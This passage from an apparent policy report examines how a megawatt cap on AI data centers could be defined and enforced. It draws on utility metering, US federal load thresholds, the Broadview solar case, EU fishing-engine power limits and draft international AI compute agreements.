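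The readings also depend on the meter's settings. A large site's current is too strong to pass through a meter, so current transformers reduce it by a fixed ratio, say 2,000 to 1, and the meter multiplies the result back up. If someone programs the meter for 1,900 to 1, every reading is 5% too low and a peak of 52 MW is recorded as 49.4 MW. The utility can find this error by comparing the meter's readings with the power leaving its own substation.

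The utility has a good reason to check the meter, because it loses money if the reading is too low. For a site that averages 45 MW, a 5% error is about 19,700 MWh a year, worth roughly $1.2 million at $60 per MWh. As with contracts, this incentive would be weaker under a cap that could make the utility lose a growing customer.

In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC raises the concern that California's rules do not require large customers to send live readings to the grid operator. It also asks about equipment to capture changes in load too fast for conventional systems, and about letting the operator disconnect large users remotely in an emergency. FERC wants these tools for reliability, but an inspector could also use the operator's readings as a second record to check the billing meter.

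### The federal survey of data centers

The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) is trying to build a national record of data center energy use. In March 2026 it started three voluntary pilot surveys, in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies in these places and planned to ask each about at least one data center. It used web forms in Texas and Washington state and interviews in the Virginia and DC area.

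The pilots cover yearly electricity use, on-site generation, PUE, servers, cooling, and the building's age and floor area. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that April, EIA (2026) explained that each data center would get only some of the questions, depending on its location. It planned to run a second group of pilots in at least three more states and to finish both groups by the end of September.

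Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked the EIA for hourly, annual and peak consumption data in a letter published by Warren's office. The EIA's reply mentions only annual consumption, which is enough to enforce a cap on yearly averages but almost useless for enforcing one on peaks. For example, a site that ran at 200 MW for only six months and a site that ran at 100 MW all year would both have used 876,000 MWh.

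The EIA had reason to begin with voluntary questions. According to Reuters reporter Kearney, it used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency miners in 2024 but halted the survey after two companies sued.

On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed a permanent annual survey, Form EIA-872, starting in 2027. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would cover data centers with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, and the EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year. Data centers would therefore qualify for the survey based on something like their rated IT load, and would report their energy use. The notice does not list the questions or state whether answering would be mandatory, though the EIA told Warren it planned a mandatory survey. Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots. The EIA would release the survey's data only as totals, so outsiders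 could not use it to check whether a particular site was under a cap.

The proposal treats a campus whose buildings share power and cooling as a reporting site, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Shared equipment is a more physical test for grouping buildings than ownership or property lines. An operator could still separate two buildings by giving each its own chillers and transformers, but this would cost far more than setting up another company.

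The same report says that Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would have the EIA add computing loads to Form 861, which utilities already complete. If both forms go ahead, the agency could compare what operators report with what their utilities report.

### The number and the aggregation rule

Federal proposals for large electricity users set thresholds from 20 to 100 MW. In October 2025 the energy secretary directed FERC to consider rules for loads above 20 MW, according to FERC's page on the proposal. In June 2026 FERC ordered grid operators to defend their current rules or propose changes within 60 days, according to White & Case. It did not adopt one national rule, and Willkie (2026) notes that the orders do not impose a single national tariff.

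In the California order, FERC suggests a threshold of 50 MW of peak load for new commercial or industrial customers. The threshold applies to the peak at a single site "behind one or more points of interconnection", so an operator could not avoid it by splitting the supply among several connections. Two bills in Congress use a 100 MW threshold, according to S&P Global (2026). The POWER Up Act applies it to a facility's "projected aggregate peak demand", while the Ratepayer Protection Act counts one or more facilities at a single site or campus together.

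The table applies these rules to a company with three new 40 MW buildings, first on one campus and then in three different towns. It assumes that the buildings peak together and connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines. The last row is a hypothetical rule for comparison.

| Rule | Threshold | One campus, 120 MW | Three towns, 40 MW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy secretary's proposal | Over 20 MW | Covered | Covered |
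| FERC's suggested definition | 50 MW per site | Covered | Not covered |
| Florida's SB 484 | 50 MW per location | Covered | Not covered |
| POWER Up Act | 100 MW per facility | Covered if the campus is one facility | Not covered |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | 100 MW per site or campus | Covered | Not covered |
| Hypothetical rule | 50 MW per building | Not covered | Not covered |

In the first case, a 100 MW threshold for the whole campus covers all three buildings, but a 50 MW threshold for each building covers none, so halving the number while counting buildings separately would weaken the rule for this company. If the buildings are in different towns, none of the site-based rules with thresholds of 50 MW or more covers the company. Only a lower threshold or one applied to each owner's total would change that.

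FERC's suggested definition has exclusions that a cap should not copy. It covers only connections above 69 kilovolts, so a 60 MW site connected at exactly 69 kilovolts would not count. It also excludes data centers connected on a power plant's side of the grid connection, because FERC deals with those separately. If a cap borrowed the definition without those separate rules, a developer could avoid the cap by building next to a power plant and connecting on its side.

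Some thresholds give companies a reason to combine sites instead of splitting them. Howland (2026) reports in *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process* that MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, has proposed a 120-day study for loads above 200 MW paired with new generation in the same zone. A developer with two neighboring 110 MW projects would want MISO to treat them as one 220 MW load, but the authority enforcing a 150 MW cap to treat them as two. Florida's tax exemption creates the same incentive to combine sites at 100 MW. If one government used a single aggregation rule for both benefits and limits, the developer's projects would be counted the same way for both.

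## Two older power caps: US renewable plants and European fishing boats

Most power thresholds for data centers date from 2023 or later, so there is little record of how operators respond to them. Two other power caps have a longer history. Since 1978 the United States has given special treatment to renewable power plants of up to 80 MW, and the European Union limits the total engine power of each member country's fishing fleet.

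### The 80 MW limit and the Broadview plant

The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) requires utilities to buy electricity from small renewable plants at favorable rates. A plant counts as small if its "power production capacity", together with that of any other facilities at the same site, is at most 80 MW. Congress did not define "power production capacity". A larger plant is legal but has no guaranteed buyer, so developers have good reason to design plants that just fit within the limit.

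In 2019 the developer of Broadview Solar, in Montana, applied to have the project recognized as a small plant. The federal appeals court ruling in *Solar Energy Industries Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2025) describes the design. The panels can generate up to 160 MW of direct current, twice the 80 MW limit, and a battery can supply up to 50 MW for four hours. All this power must pass through inverters, which convert it to the alternating current the grid uses. Together, the inverters can send out no more than 80 MW. On a sunny afternoon the panels can send 80 MW through the inverters and charge the battery with another 50 MW. At night the battery feeds the inverters instead.

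FERC decides which plants qualify. Since a 1981 decision about a geothermal plant, it had counted the most power a plant could send to the grid. In September 2020 it instead counted Broadview's panels, at 160 MW, and rejected the application. Six months later it reversed itself and approved the plant at 80 MW.

NorthWestern Energy, the utility that would have to buy the power, and the Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade association, challenged the approval. The D.C. Circuit upheld FERC in 2023. The judges deferred to FERC's interpretation, according to Justia's summary of *Solar Energy Industries Association v. FERC* (2023). At the time, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

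The Supreme Court ended that deference in June 2024, in *Loper Bright*. Days later it vacated the Broadview ruling and told the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Vacates and Remands D.C. Circuit's Decision in Broadview Solar Case* (2024). On 9 September 2025 the D.C. Circuit again ruled for FERC, two to one, but this time because the majority itself thought 80 MW was the best reading of the law.

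The ruling on the undefined term "power production capacity" came six years after Broadview applied. The definition should now be more stable, because Bartholomew, Shkuta and McCarthy (2025) point out in *DC Circuit Charts Path On FERC Orders In Loper Bright Era* that FERC has less freedom to redefine a term once a court has found its best reading.

### Counting equipment or deliverable output

The dispute produced three figures for the same plant.

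| What to count | Who favored it | Broadview | Within 80 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panels' maximum output | FERC in 2020, the utilities | 160 MW | No |
| Power to the grid plus power to the battery | The dissenting judge | 130 MW | No |
| The most power the plant can send to the grid at once | FERC in 2021, the court's majority | 80 MW | Yes |

The utilities argued from PURPA's wording. In dictionaries of the 1970s, "power" includes both direct and alternating current, and "produce" means to make something, whether or not anyone delivers it. Elsewhere in the law, Congress wrote "transmission capacity" when it meant the ability to deliver power. In 2020, FERC relied on an argument from the law's purpose, that Congress wanted to help small plants and a developer who deliberately builds a 160 MW array has not built a small plant.

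The majority put more weight on the word "facility". The panels are only one part of the facility, and on their own they produce no power that the grid can use. The judges also cited FERC's 1981 reasoning that small plants often use standard parts, some much larger than the plant needs. One part's rating can therefore be a poor guide to the whole plant, as it is for a data center with oversized transformers.

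Judge Walker, who dissented, agreed that the panels' rating was the wrong measure but wanted to count the power that charges the battery, because customers eventually use it too. At midday the plant makes 80 MW for immediate sale and 50 MW for sale after dark. The majority replied that the two amounts never reach the grid at the same time, so customers could never receive 130 MW at once.

Walker accepts that a plant with the same panels and inverters but no battery would qualify, although it would waste up to half its output. Under his method, adding a battery to save some of that power would make the plant too large, even though the grid would never receive more than 80 MW. For a law about what utilities have to buy, the majority's reading is probably better.

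But the battery does let Broadview sell more energy each year. FERC put the plant's capacity factor (its average output as a share of its 80 MW maximum) at about 35–40%, compared with 25–30% for a solar plant without a battery. That is roughly 245,000–280,000 MWh a year instead of 175,000–210,000 MWh, or at least a third more. This is legal because PURPA limits power, not energy. A limit on a data center's peak power would likewise allow its yearly energy use to rise if the operator ran it more steadily.

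Walker also found that the majority's definition, read literally, leaves out power used on site, a gap that matters more for data centers. At the hearing, FERC's lawyer conceded that power used on site for something useful, such as a factory, would probably count toward the 80 MW. If a plant sends 80 MW to the grid and another 50 MW to a data center next door, it is a 130 MW plant under that concession but an 80 MW plant under the majority's definition. A drafter who caps "output to the grid" should expect someone to supply a customer directly so that the power isn't counted.

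#### The device that sets the limit

Broadview qualifies because its inverters limit its output. If the owner installed a second set of the same size, the plant could send out up to 160 MW on a sunny day without adding panels. The reliability of a cap on deliverable output therefore depends on the device that limits the output.

Broadview's inverters are a fairly trustworthy limit. Inverters for 80 MW are large and expensive, and any extra power would show up at NorthWestern's connection. NorthWestern fought for years to avoid buying Broadview's power, so it would very likely report the plant for exceeding its limit. A data center's limiting device may be only a breaker setting or a chip's power limit, and its utility has less reason to report extra demand.

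### The distance rule

Broadview is one of four solar projects in a complex that Walker says could deliver 620 MW, nearly eight times the limit. Four plants at the limit would deliver 320 MW, so either some of the projects exceed the limit or the 620 MW, which comes from a brief for the utilities, includes more than output to the grid. PURPA counts facilities at the same site together to stop developers from splitting a large plant into several small ones, but it leaves FERC to define a site.

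FERC uses distance to decide whether plants count as one site. Broadview is more than a mile from the other projects, so FERC assessed it alone. In 2020, FERC changed the rule so that a utility can try to show that affiliated plants between one and ten miles apart are really one site. The change makes the rule harder to exploit but less predictable for the developer.

Anyone with a map can apply a one-mile test, but developers can also use it to work out exactly how far apart to build. Solar developers who do this pay for extra cable and perhaps a second grid connection. An AI developer would pay for these too, but the distance would barely affect the computers, since a signal crosses a mile of optical fiber in about 8 microseconds. Two halls on either side of the gap could still train one model together, so a cap on computing would need to account for ownership and network links as well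 as distance.

### Certified engine power in European fishing fleets

The European Union limits fishing capacity to help prevent overfishing. Each member country has one ceiling for its fleet's total engine power, in kilowatts, and another for its tonnage. Some fisheries also have limits in kilowatt-days, which are engine power multiplied by days of fishing. A boat with a 200 kW certificate that fishes for 100 days uses 20,000 kilowatt-days. If its engine delivers 400 kW, its actual effort could be 40,000 kilowatt-days, but the official count is still 20,000.

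The certified figure is the most power the engine can produce continuously, measured at the engine's output. The European Commission's *Technical guidance for the monitoring, certification and verification of engine power* (2025) explains how authorities should establish it. Most boats above 120 kW must have their engine power certified, with exceptions such as boats that use only static gear. An authority may issue a certificate only if the engine cannot exceed the stated power.

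The guidance requires a boat's registered power to include any overload power the engine can produce for short periods, as well as the power of auxiliary motors that help turn the propeller. If a boat has a registered power of 250 kW and a 50 kW electric booster, its main engine may have at most 200 kW.

#### Derating and how owners undo it

An owner licensed for 200 kW may still want a larger engine. The usual solution is derating, which means modifying an engine to produce less power than its design allows. A mechanic can restrict how much fuel enters the cylinders, change when it enters, or lower the engine's maximum speed. Under the guidance, a modification counts as derating only if nobody can raise the power again.

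That condition is hard to meet. On some older engines, a bolt sets the maximum speed, and turning it raises the limit. If a seal stops the bolt from turning, the owner may be able to get the same effect by grinding down its end. Under the guidance, inspectors should therefore also record the bolt's length. An owner can also replace the fuel pump or control computer and fit a forged identification plate. On electronic engines, someone with the right software can rewrite the settings that determine how much power the engine delivers. This is much like raising the power limit on an AI chip.

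Seals make some of these changes visible but cannot prevent them all. An inspector also has to know the particular engine well enough to seal the right parts.

The guidance therefore recommends refusing engines that are far too large for the declared power. In its invented example, an owner wants to declare 200 kW for an engine type with a continuous rating of up to 368 kW, while the same manufacturer sells a smaller type with a continuous rating of up to 261 kW. The authority should reject the larger type, even if the seller documents that this particular engine produces only 200 kW. If the owner later undid the derating, the larger engine could run continuously at 84% above its certificate, compared with about 30% for the smaller one.

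#### The 2019 tests

In 2019 the European Commission published a study of engine checks in 15 member countries. Its consultants tested 68 boats in 14 of them. According to Siggins (2019), in *EU Report on Fishing Vessel Engine Power*, the inspectors temporarily attached strain gauges, which detect tiny deformations, to the propeller shaft to measure its torque, or twisting force. A second instrument measured how fast the shaft turned. They took readings while the boat traveled at full engine speed, fished, or pulled against a fixed point.

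Power is torque multiplied by rotational speed. If a shaft carries 10,000 newton-meters of torque at 300 revolutions per minute, its power is

10,000 × 2π × 300 ÷ 60 ≈ 314,000 watts, or 314 kW.

The gearbox sits between the engine and the shaft and loses some power. If it loses 4%, a reading of 314 kW at the shaft means the engine is producing about 327 kW (314 ÷ 0.96). A boat certified at 320 kW would pass without this correction and fail with it, so the result depends on where power is measured, as it does with PUE.

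The measured power exceeded the certified power in 51% of the tests. For another 16% of the boats, the consultants found only secondary signs of a violation, such as a seal that did not match the declared setting. About 35% showed no signs of one. (These shares add up to 102%, perhaps because of rounding or because the first is a share of tests and the others are shares of boats.)

The 51% is a poor estimate for the whole European fleet. The sample was small, and the Commission had asked the consultants to follow up complaints about part of the Spanish fleet and one Irish boat, which probably raised the share. Other problems lowered it. The tests were meant to be unannounced, but the consultants suspected that local authorities had warned Irish owners. They found evidence that someone had tampered with the engine settings on one Irish boat before the test, and the boat's master refused to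 set the propeller blades above 72% of full pitch, which limits the load on the engine. A boat in France evaded its test, and the consultants could not test any in Greece.

Even with these weaknesses, the study is strong evidence that certificates alone did not keep engines within their limits. Official checks were also rare. According to Siggins, only 11 of the 15 countries had a plan for choosing boats to check, and five had carried out checks only once between 2012 and 2014.

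#### A larger gap in Spain

More recent claims about Spain are more serious, but the evidence for them is weaker. *Engines Under Control* (2025), by the ocean conservation group Oceana, concludes that 47 of the 50 boats it studied in the Spanish Mediterranean appeared to have engines well above their certified power. The 50 boats were certified for a total of 14,393 horsepower but actually had 32,980, according to Oceanographic's *Engine fraud is undermining Spanish sustainable fishing efforts*. If those figures are right, 56% of the boats' power was missing from the register.

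Oceana relied on dockside observation, interviews and official documents. Its notes on method mention no shaft measurements, and it does not claim that the 50 boats represent the whole fleet. But some fishers openly describe the same practice. One told the Green European Journal that his family's previous boat had more than 1,000 horsepower on a license for 500.

Oceana also blames manufacturers, installers and certification bodies. A data-center cap that accepts a certificate from a company the owner pays could have the same problem.

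### Checks after certification

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2021) calls physical tests expensive and often ineffective, because an owner can discreetly change an engine's output during or after a test. It favors continuous monitoring for at least some of the fleet.

According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (July 2026), the Commission then opened talks with member countries about their engine checks, including 15 formal dialogues of the kind that can precede legal action. A 2023 law required continuous monitoring of engine power on high-risk boats from 10 January 2028, almost nine years after the study.

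On the same date, boats whose engines were last installed or modified before May 2011 will lose their exemption from certification. An owner could avoid certification for more than 16 years by keeping an old engine. A data-center cap that exempts existing equipment would have this problem for less time, because AI chips become outdated much faster than marine engines. However, the exempt buildings and grid connections could last for decades.

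A boat with an approved monitoring system will no longer need the usual physical tests, because authorities can examine its recorded power instead. Someone could then evade the cap by tampering with the monitor, so the European Union's *Control Regulation* lists manipulating a monitoring device as an infringement, as well as manipulating the engine.

Owners also need a way to correct a false figure. In England, *If your vessel's engine exceeds its declared power*, advice from the fisheries regulator (MMO), lets an owner either derate the engine and have it retested or add kilowatts to the license. Adding kilowatts corrects the register without changing the engine, but the fleet's total power stays capped only if those kilowatts come from another boat. A data-center cap with a similar option would therefore need a fixed pool of megawatts.

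The data-center equivalent of an engine certificate is a document stating the installed IT rating or the rated IT load. Either figure can be correct when an engineer signs it and wrong a month later, after the operator has added servers or changed their settings. A cap on certified ratings therefore needs unannounced visits or continuous readings for as long as it applies.

The European method for choosing which boats to inspect could also work for data centers. Authorities must treat an unusually high ratio of engine power to tonnage as a warning sign. Data-center inspectors could look for cooling equipment or transformers that are much too large for the declared computing load. The mismatch might have an innocent explanation, such as a planned expansion, but it would help inspectors decide where to look first.

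### Where computing loads differ

Generators and engines supply power, while a data center consumes it, and a cap on computing is meant to limit what the computers do with that power. Broadview sells power, and 80 MW is the amount a customer can receive. Engine power is a rougher measure of a fishing boat's catch, but a stronger engine can pull a larger net. Megawatts are an even looser measure of computing, because new chips do more calculations with the same power. A certified 75 MW site could double its computing by replacing its chips, without changing any power reading.

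A power plant that sells only to the grid also has a convenient place to measure its output. At Broadview, all the output passes through the inverters and then NorthWestern's connection. At an AI site with its own turbines, the closest equivalent is the entrance to the data halls, which is inside the operator's building.

In one respect, data centers are easier to monitor than fishing boats. Member countries reported 68,085 valid fishing licenses in 2024, and inspectors often have to attach a sensor to a moving shaft at sea. Epoch AI's database covers 99 AI data centers, all in fixed locations, and large sites already have many power meters. An inspectorate could monitor every large site continuously instead of testing a sample. It would probably have to, because a single undeclared 1,000 MW data center could be enough to train a leading AI model, while a single boat with twice its certified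 power adds little to overfishing.

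## A megawatt limit in an AI agreement: which facilities each definition would bind

Most draft AI agreements limit computing directly, so they don't have to specify which megawatts count. They usually measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication by a chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The paper estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

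### Limits in operations and chips

The MIRI draft would also require anyone with a cluster of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" to keep it in a monitored facility. *Article II*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines the unit as the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. The notes to *Article V*, on the same site, explain why the limit is 16. At 8-bit precision and half their top speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of an unmonitored cluster could train a small model but would struggle to train a prohibited one. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 kept the same thresholds.

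Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Four set numerical limits, all in operations, operations per second or chips rather than megawatts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would limit a training run to 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would both set that limit at 10²⁷ and would also limit a cluster's speed, to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second respectively. Aguirre argues that such limits should be "as unambiguous as possible". A limit in megawatts would be ambiguous unless the agreement defined which power counts. Plan A, a more recent proposal for the United States and China, is also based on chips. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of chips at audited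 sites.

In these proposals, electricity mainly helps inspectors find chips. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring power consumption. Scher and colleagues, for instance, suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that none has been turned into a data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives reasons for tracking chips instead of data centers. A developer may be able to train one model across many buildings, and governments can follow chips from the factory because only a few companies make them.

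At least one proposal would set a limit in units of power. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the investor Albert Wenger's blog, Continuations, calls for a deal between the United States and China on "how many GW of additional data centers can be built", but does not specify which measure of power to use. The post suggests that each country declare its data centers of a gigawatt or more, and that inspectors use seals, cameras and visits, as they do at nuclear sites. A data center with 900 MW of computers might then fall outside the declared group, or inside it if the drafters counted its grid connection instead.

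An AI agreement with a megawatt limit is not close. In September 2026 President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow development of the most advanced models, and the executive behind it conceded that a verifiable limit with China may not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

The best argument for a limit in megawatts is that electricity meters already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools, such as meters built into chips, that are not yet good enough to enforce a treaty. A power limit is cruder than a limit on computing operations, but governments could start enforcing it with equipment they can buy now.

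### Converting chips to megawatts

Turning a chip limit into a power limit requires a conversion rate, and published rates differ. Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten put 10,000 at about 10 MW, which implies about 100 MW for 100,000. Both estimates are based on Nvidia's data sheet for the same eight-chip server.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives figures that account for the gap. The server is rated at 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip, and in practice draws about 80% of that. The 130 MW is therefore the installed IT rating, and the 100 MW is close to what the servers draw. (Koopmanschap and Barten do not explain their figure, so this is an inference.)

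| What the megawatts measure | Per H100 | 100,000 H100s | H100s under a 75 MW cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips' own maximum | 0.70 kW | 70 MW | 107,000 |
| Installed IT rating | 1.275 kW | 128 MW | 58,800 |
| Computing power in practice | 1.02 kW | 102 MW | 73,500 |
| Whole site at a PUE of 1.25 | 1.275 kW | 128 MW | 58,800 |
| Whole site if cooling adds 60% | 1.63 kW | 163 MW | 46,000 |

The last row uses Parshall's assumption for small, improvised clusters. The installed rating equals the whole-site figure at a PUE of 1.25 only by coincidence, because the servers draw 80% of their rating and adding 25% for overhead brings the total back to the full rating. Two negotiators could agree on "130 MW for 100,000 chips" while one meant nameplate power and the other meant power measured at the utility's meter. They would discover the disagreement when a site improved its cooling or installed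 a different server, because the two figures would no longer match.

Koopmanschap and Barten also treat the 10 MW as the draw of the whole facility. At a site with 10,000 H100s, the computers alone would draw about that much. Cooling and losses, at a PUE of 1.25, would bring the total to nearly 13 MW.

#### The draft limits in megawatts

The next table converts the proposed limits on chips and speed to an installed IT rating, based on H100 servers and 16-bit operations. If a treaty counted 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast, the megawatts in every row but the first would halve.

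| Limit | What it triggers | H100s | Installed IT rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | Monitoring | 16 | 0.02 MW |
| 10¹⁷ operations per second | License | 101 | 0.13 MW |
| 10¹⁸ operations per second | License | 1,010 | 1.3 MW |
| 10¹⁹ operations per second | Ban | 10,100 | 13 MW |
| 10²⁰ operations per second | Ban | 101,000 | 129 MW |

A 75 MW cap would allow nearly six times as much computing capacity as Miotti and colleagues' ban, but less than Aguirre's. It would be far looser than the MIRI draft. At the speed assumed in the notes to that draft's Article V, the 58,800 H100s allowed under the cap would reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five hours.

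A limit on total operations has no fixed equivalent in megawatts, because the total also depends on time. Sixteen H100s running for two years do the same amount of computing as 58,800 running for five hours, and both use about 286 MWh. A power cap slows large training runs but doesn't rule them out. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s, drawing 32 MW with cooling, could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. That site would be well within a 75 MW cap under any definition. A power cap therefore suits an agreement to slow AI development, like the one on Continuations, much better than an agreement to stop it.

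#### How a fixed cap loosens

Scher and Thiergart use an Epoch AI estimate that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which would double the computing possible under a fixed cap every 18 months.

Server ratings suggest that efficiency may be growing more slowly. An eight-chip server with Nvidia's B200 is rated at 14.3 kW and has the computing power of about 18 H100s, according to Parshall, or 0.79 kW per H100-equivalent. A liquid-cooled server with the related GB200 needs about 0.66 kW per H100-equivalent. These servers are 1.6 and 1.9 times as efficient as the H100 server, but Nvidia announced the two generations two years apart, so efficiency grew 27–39% a year. This comparison is for 16-bit arithmetic and excludes gains from using less precise numbers.

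The table shows both rates for a site that replaces all its servers each time. The last column gives the cap that would hold the site's computing at its starting level. The lower figure is for 60% growth and the higher is for 30%.

| Years after the cap begins | H100-equivalents at 30% growth | H100-equivalents at 60% growth | Cap for constant computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58,800 | 58,800 | 75 MW |
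| 1 | 76,000 | 94,000 | 47–58 MW |
| 3 | 129,000 | 241,000 | 18–34 MW |
| 5 | 218,000 | 617,000 | 7–20 MW |

A treaty could lower the cap every year, but the negotiators would have to guess how fast computing per watt will grow. If they scheduled cuts to offset 60% annual growth and got 30%, a site at the limit would lose nearly a fifth of its computing each year, even if it always bought the newest chips. If they planned for 30% and got 60%, its computing would grow by 23% a year. Better algorithms loosen the cap further. Parshall estimates that algorithms currently improve threefold a year, so developers need about a third as much computing each year to train a model of the same ability.

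### Five sites under a 75 MW cap

Site A is the 120 MW reference site from earlier in this report. The other four are also hypothetical.

- B gets 50 MW from the grid and the rest from its own turbines.
- C is a large campus with few tenants so far.
- D runs at full power for about half the year and is nearly idle for the rest.
- E consists of three adjoining buildings with separate owners.

All figures are in megawatts. A site is over the cap if its figure exceeds 75 MW. The metered figure for site B includes the power from its turbines.

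| Definition | A: reference | B: self-powered | C: half-empty | D: bursts | E: three buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection capacity | 120, over | 50, under | 300, over | 160, over | 40 each, under |
| Contracted capacity | 100, over | 50, under | 200, over | 150, over | 40 each, under |
| Rated IT load | 80, over | 120, over | 160, over | 120, over | 40 each, under |
| Installed IT rating | 72, under | 115, over | 50, under | 115, over | 40 each, under |
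| Metered peak | 70, under | 130, over | 45, under | 125, over | 40 each, under |
| Metered average | 60, under | 120, over | 35, under | 65, under | 40 each, under |

No site is over the cap on every definition. Rated IT load catches four of the five, while the yearly average catches only B.

#### Why the verdicts change

Site A exceeds the limit under the three definitions that count capacity and falls below it under the three that count installed servers or actual use. It is only 5 MW over on rated IT load and 3 MW under on installed IT rating, so a small change in how engineers rate the halls or servers would reverse either result.

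B is the opposite case, because its grid connection and contract cover less than half of the power it draws. It would meet a cap on either one, even though it has the highest average power of the five sites. B exceeds the cap when inspectors measure power at the building, but if they read only the utility's meter, it would also pass both metered tests.

C has the largest connection, contract and halls in the table, but it uses less power than any other site except the separate buildings at E. It has filled only 50 MW of its 160 MW rated IT load. A cap on rated IT load would block C because of servers it might install later, whereas a cap on installed servers would not affect it until it installed them.

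D's result changes only in the last row, because its idle months bring its average down to 65 MW, although it draws up to 125 MW while running. B and D have the same installed IT rating, 115 MW, which is about 90,000 H100s. At the speed assumed in the notes to Article V, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, in 130 days. D runs for about 180 days a year, so it could complete such a run and still comply with a cap on its yearly average.

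The installed IT rating and the metered peak give the same result at all five sites, but this would not be true of every site, because only the metered peak includes cooling. A site with 70 MW of servers that draw 62 MW would be under the limit by IT rating, but at a PUE of 1.25 its metered peak would be about 78 MW, which is over the limit.

#### Three buildings or one

E passes every definition because each of its three buildings is below the limit on its own. Counted as one facility, they would total 120 MW and exceed the cap under every definition, assuming they peak together. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take just over a year in one building, but 124 days if all three were linked without losses.

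The MIRI draft would probably count the three adjoining buildings together. As Parshall summarizes it, chips form one cluster, regardless of who owns them, if they are in the same place, if their owners have networked them to run work together, or if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second. The buildings are arguably in the same place, and if someone disputed that, an inspector could look for the network link.

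This rule handles E better than an ownership test would, since three companies can share a training run as easily as three subsidiaries. Like New York's order, it burdens unrelated neighbors, but a treaty could exempt firms that open their network rooms to inspectors and prove that their computers exchange no data. The 25-gigabit limit is also less strict than it looks, because distributed training can use fairly slow links. Each group of chips works on its own copy of the model and exchanges updates only occasionally. Parshall finds that this requires little extra computing unless there are many groups with limited memory and bandwidth.

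#### A different number, or a national total

Changing the cap would not make the definitions agree. At 130 MW, B would pass every test because none of its figures exceeds the cap. C would still fail three tests, although its average power draw is less than a third of B's.

A cap on each country's total would make E's boundaries irrelevant, since all three buildings would count however they were divided into facilities. The total would still depend heavily on the definition of power. If a country had only these five sites, its total would be 750 MW by connection capacity, 620 MW by contract, 600 MW by rated IT load, 472 MW by installed IT rating, 490 MW by the sum of metered peaks and 400 MW by metered average.

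The Continuations proposal would limit additions. If negotiators counted new rated IT load, C could install another 110 MW of servers in its existing halls without adding to its country's count. If they counted installed servers, those 110 MW would use up the allowance, but the country could build any number of empty halls. The deal would need a common starting date and a count, using the same definition, of what each country had on that date.

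### What a foreign inspector could check

Domestic regulators can rely to some extent on the utility's records, because the utility is a separate company from the data center's operator. A foreign inspector may suspect the government itself, and the government may own the utility. China's State Grid is state-owned, and so is the TVA, which supplies the Colossus sites. Documents from either would be weaker evidence under a treaty than under a domestic law.

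| Definition | What the inspector checks | Access required | When a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection capacity | Power lines and substations in satellite images | None | During construction |
| Contracted capacity | The agreement and the utility's files | Confidential records | On signing, if the parties file an honest copy |
| Rated IT load | Cooling equipment in images, then design drawings | None at first, then occasional visits | During construction |
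| Installed IT rating | Servers in the halls, compared with sales records | Repeated visits or permanent cameras | At the next visit, or within days with cameras |
| Metered peak | Sealed meters on every supply | Permanent equipment on site | Within 15 minutes, if the meters report live |
| Metered average | The same meters, or monthly totals from them | Permanent equipment, but less detailed data | After up to a year |

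#### Satellite images

Governments can take satellite images without permission from the country under inspection, and a 75 MW site is large enough to find in them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an automated classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. Cooling equipment is the main clue. About 43% of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a building of 2,000 square meters stands out. According to the notes to Article V, governments are expected to locate large data centers within days or weeks.

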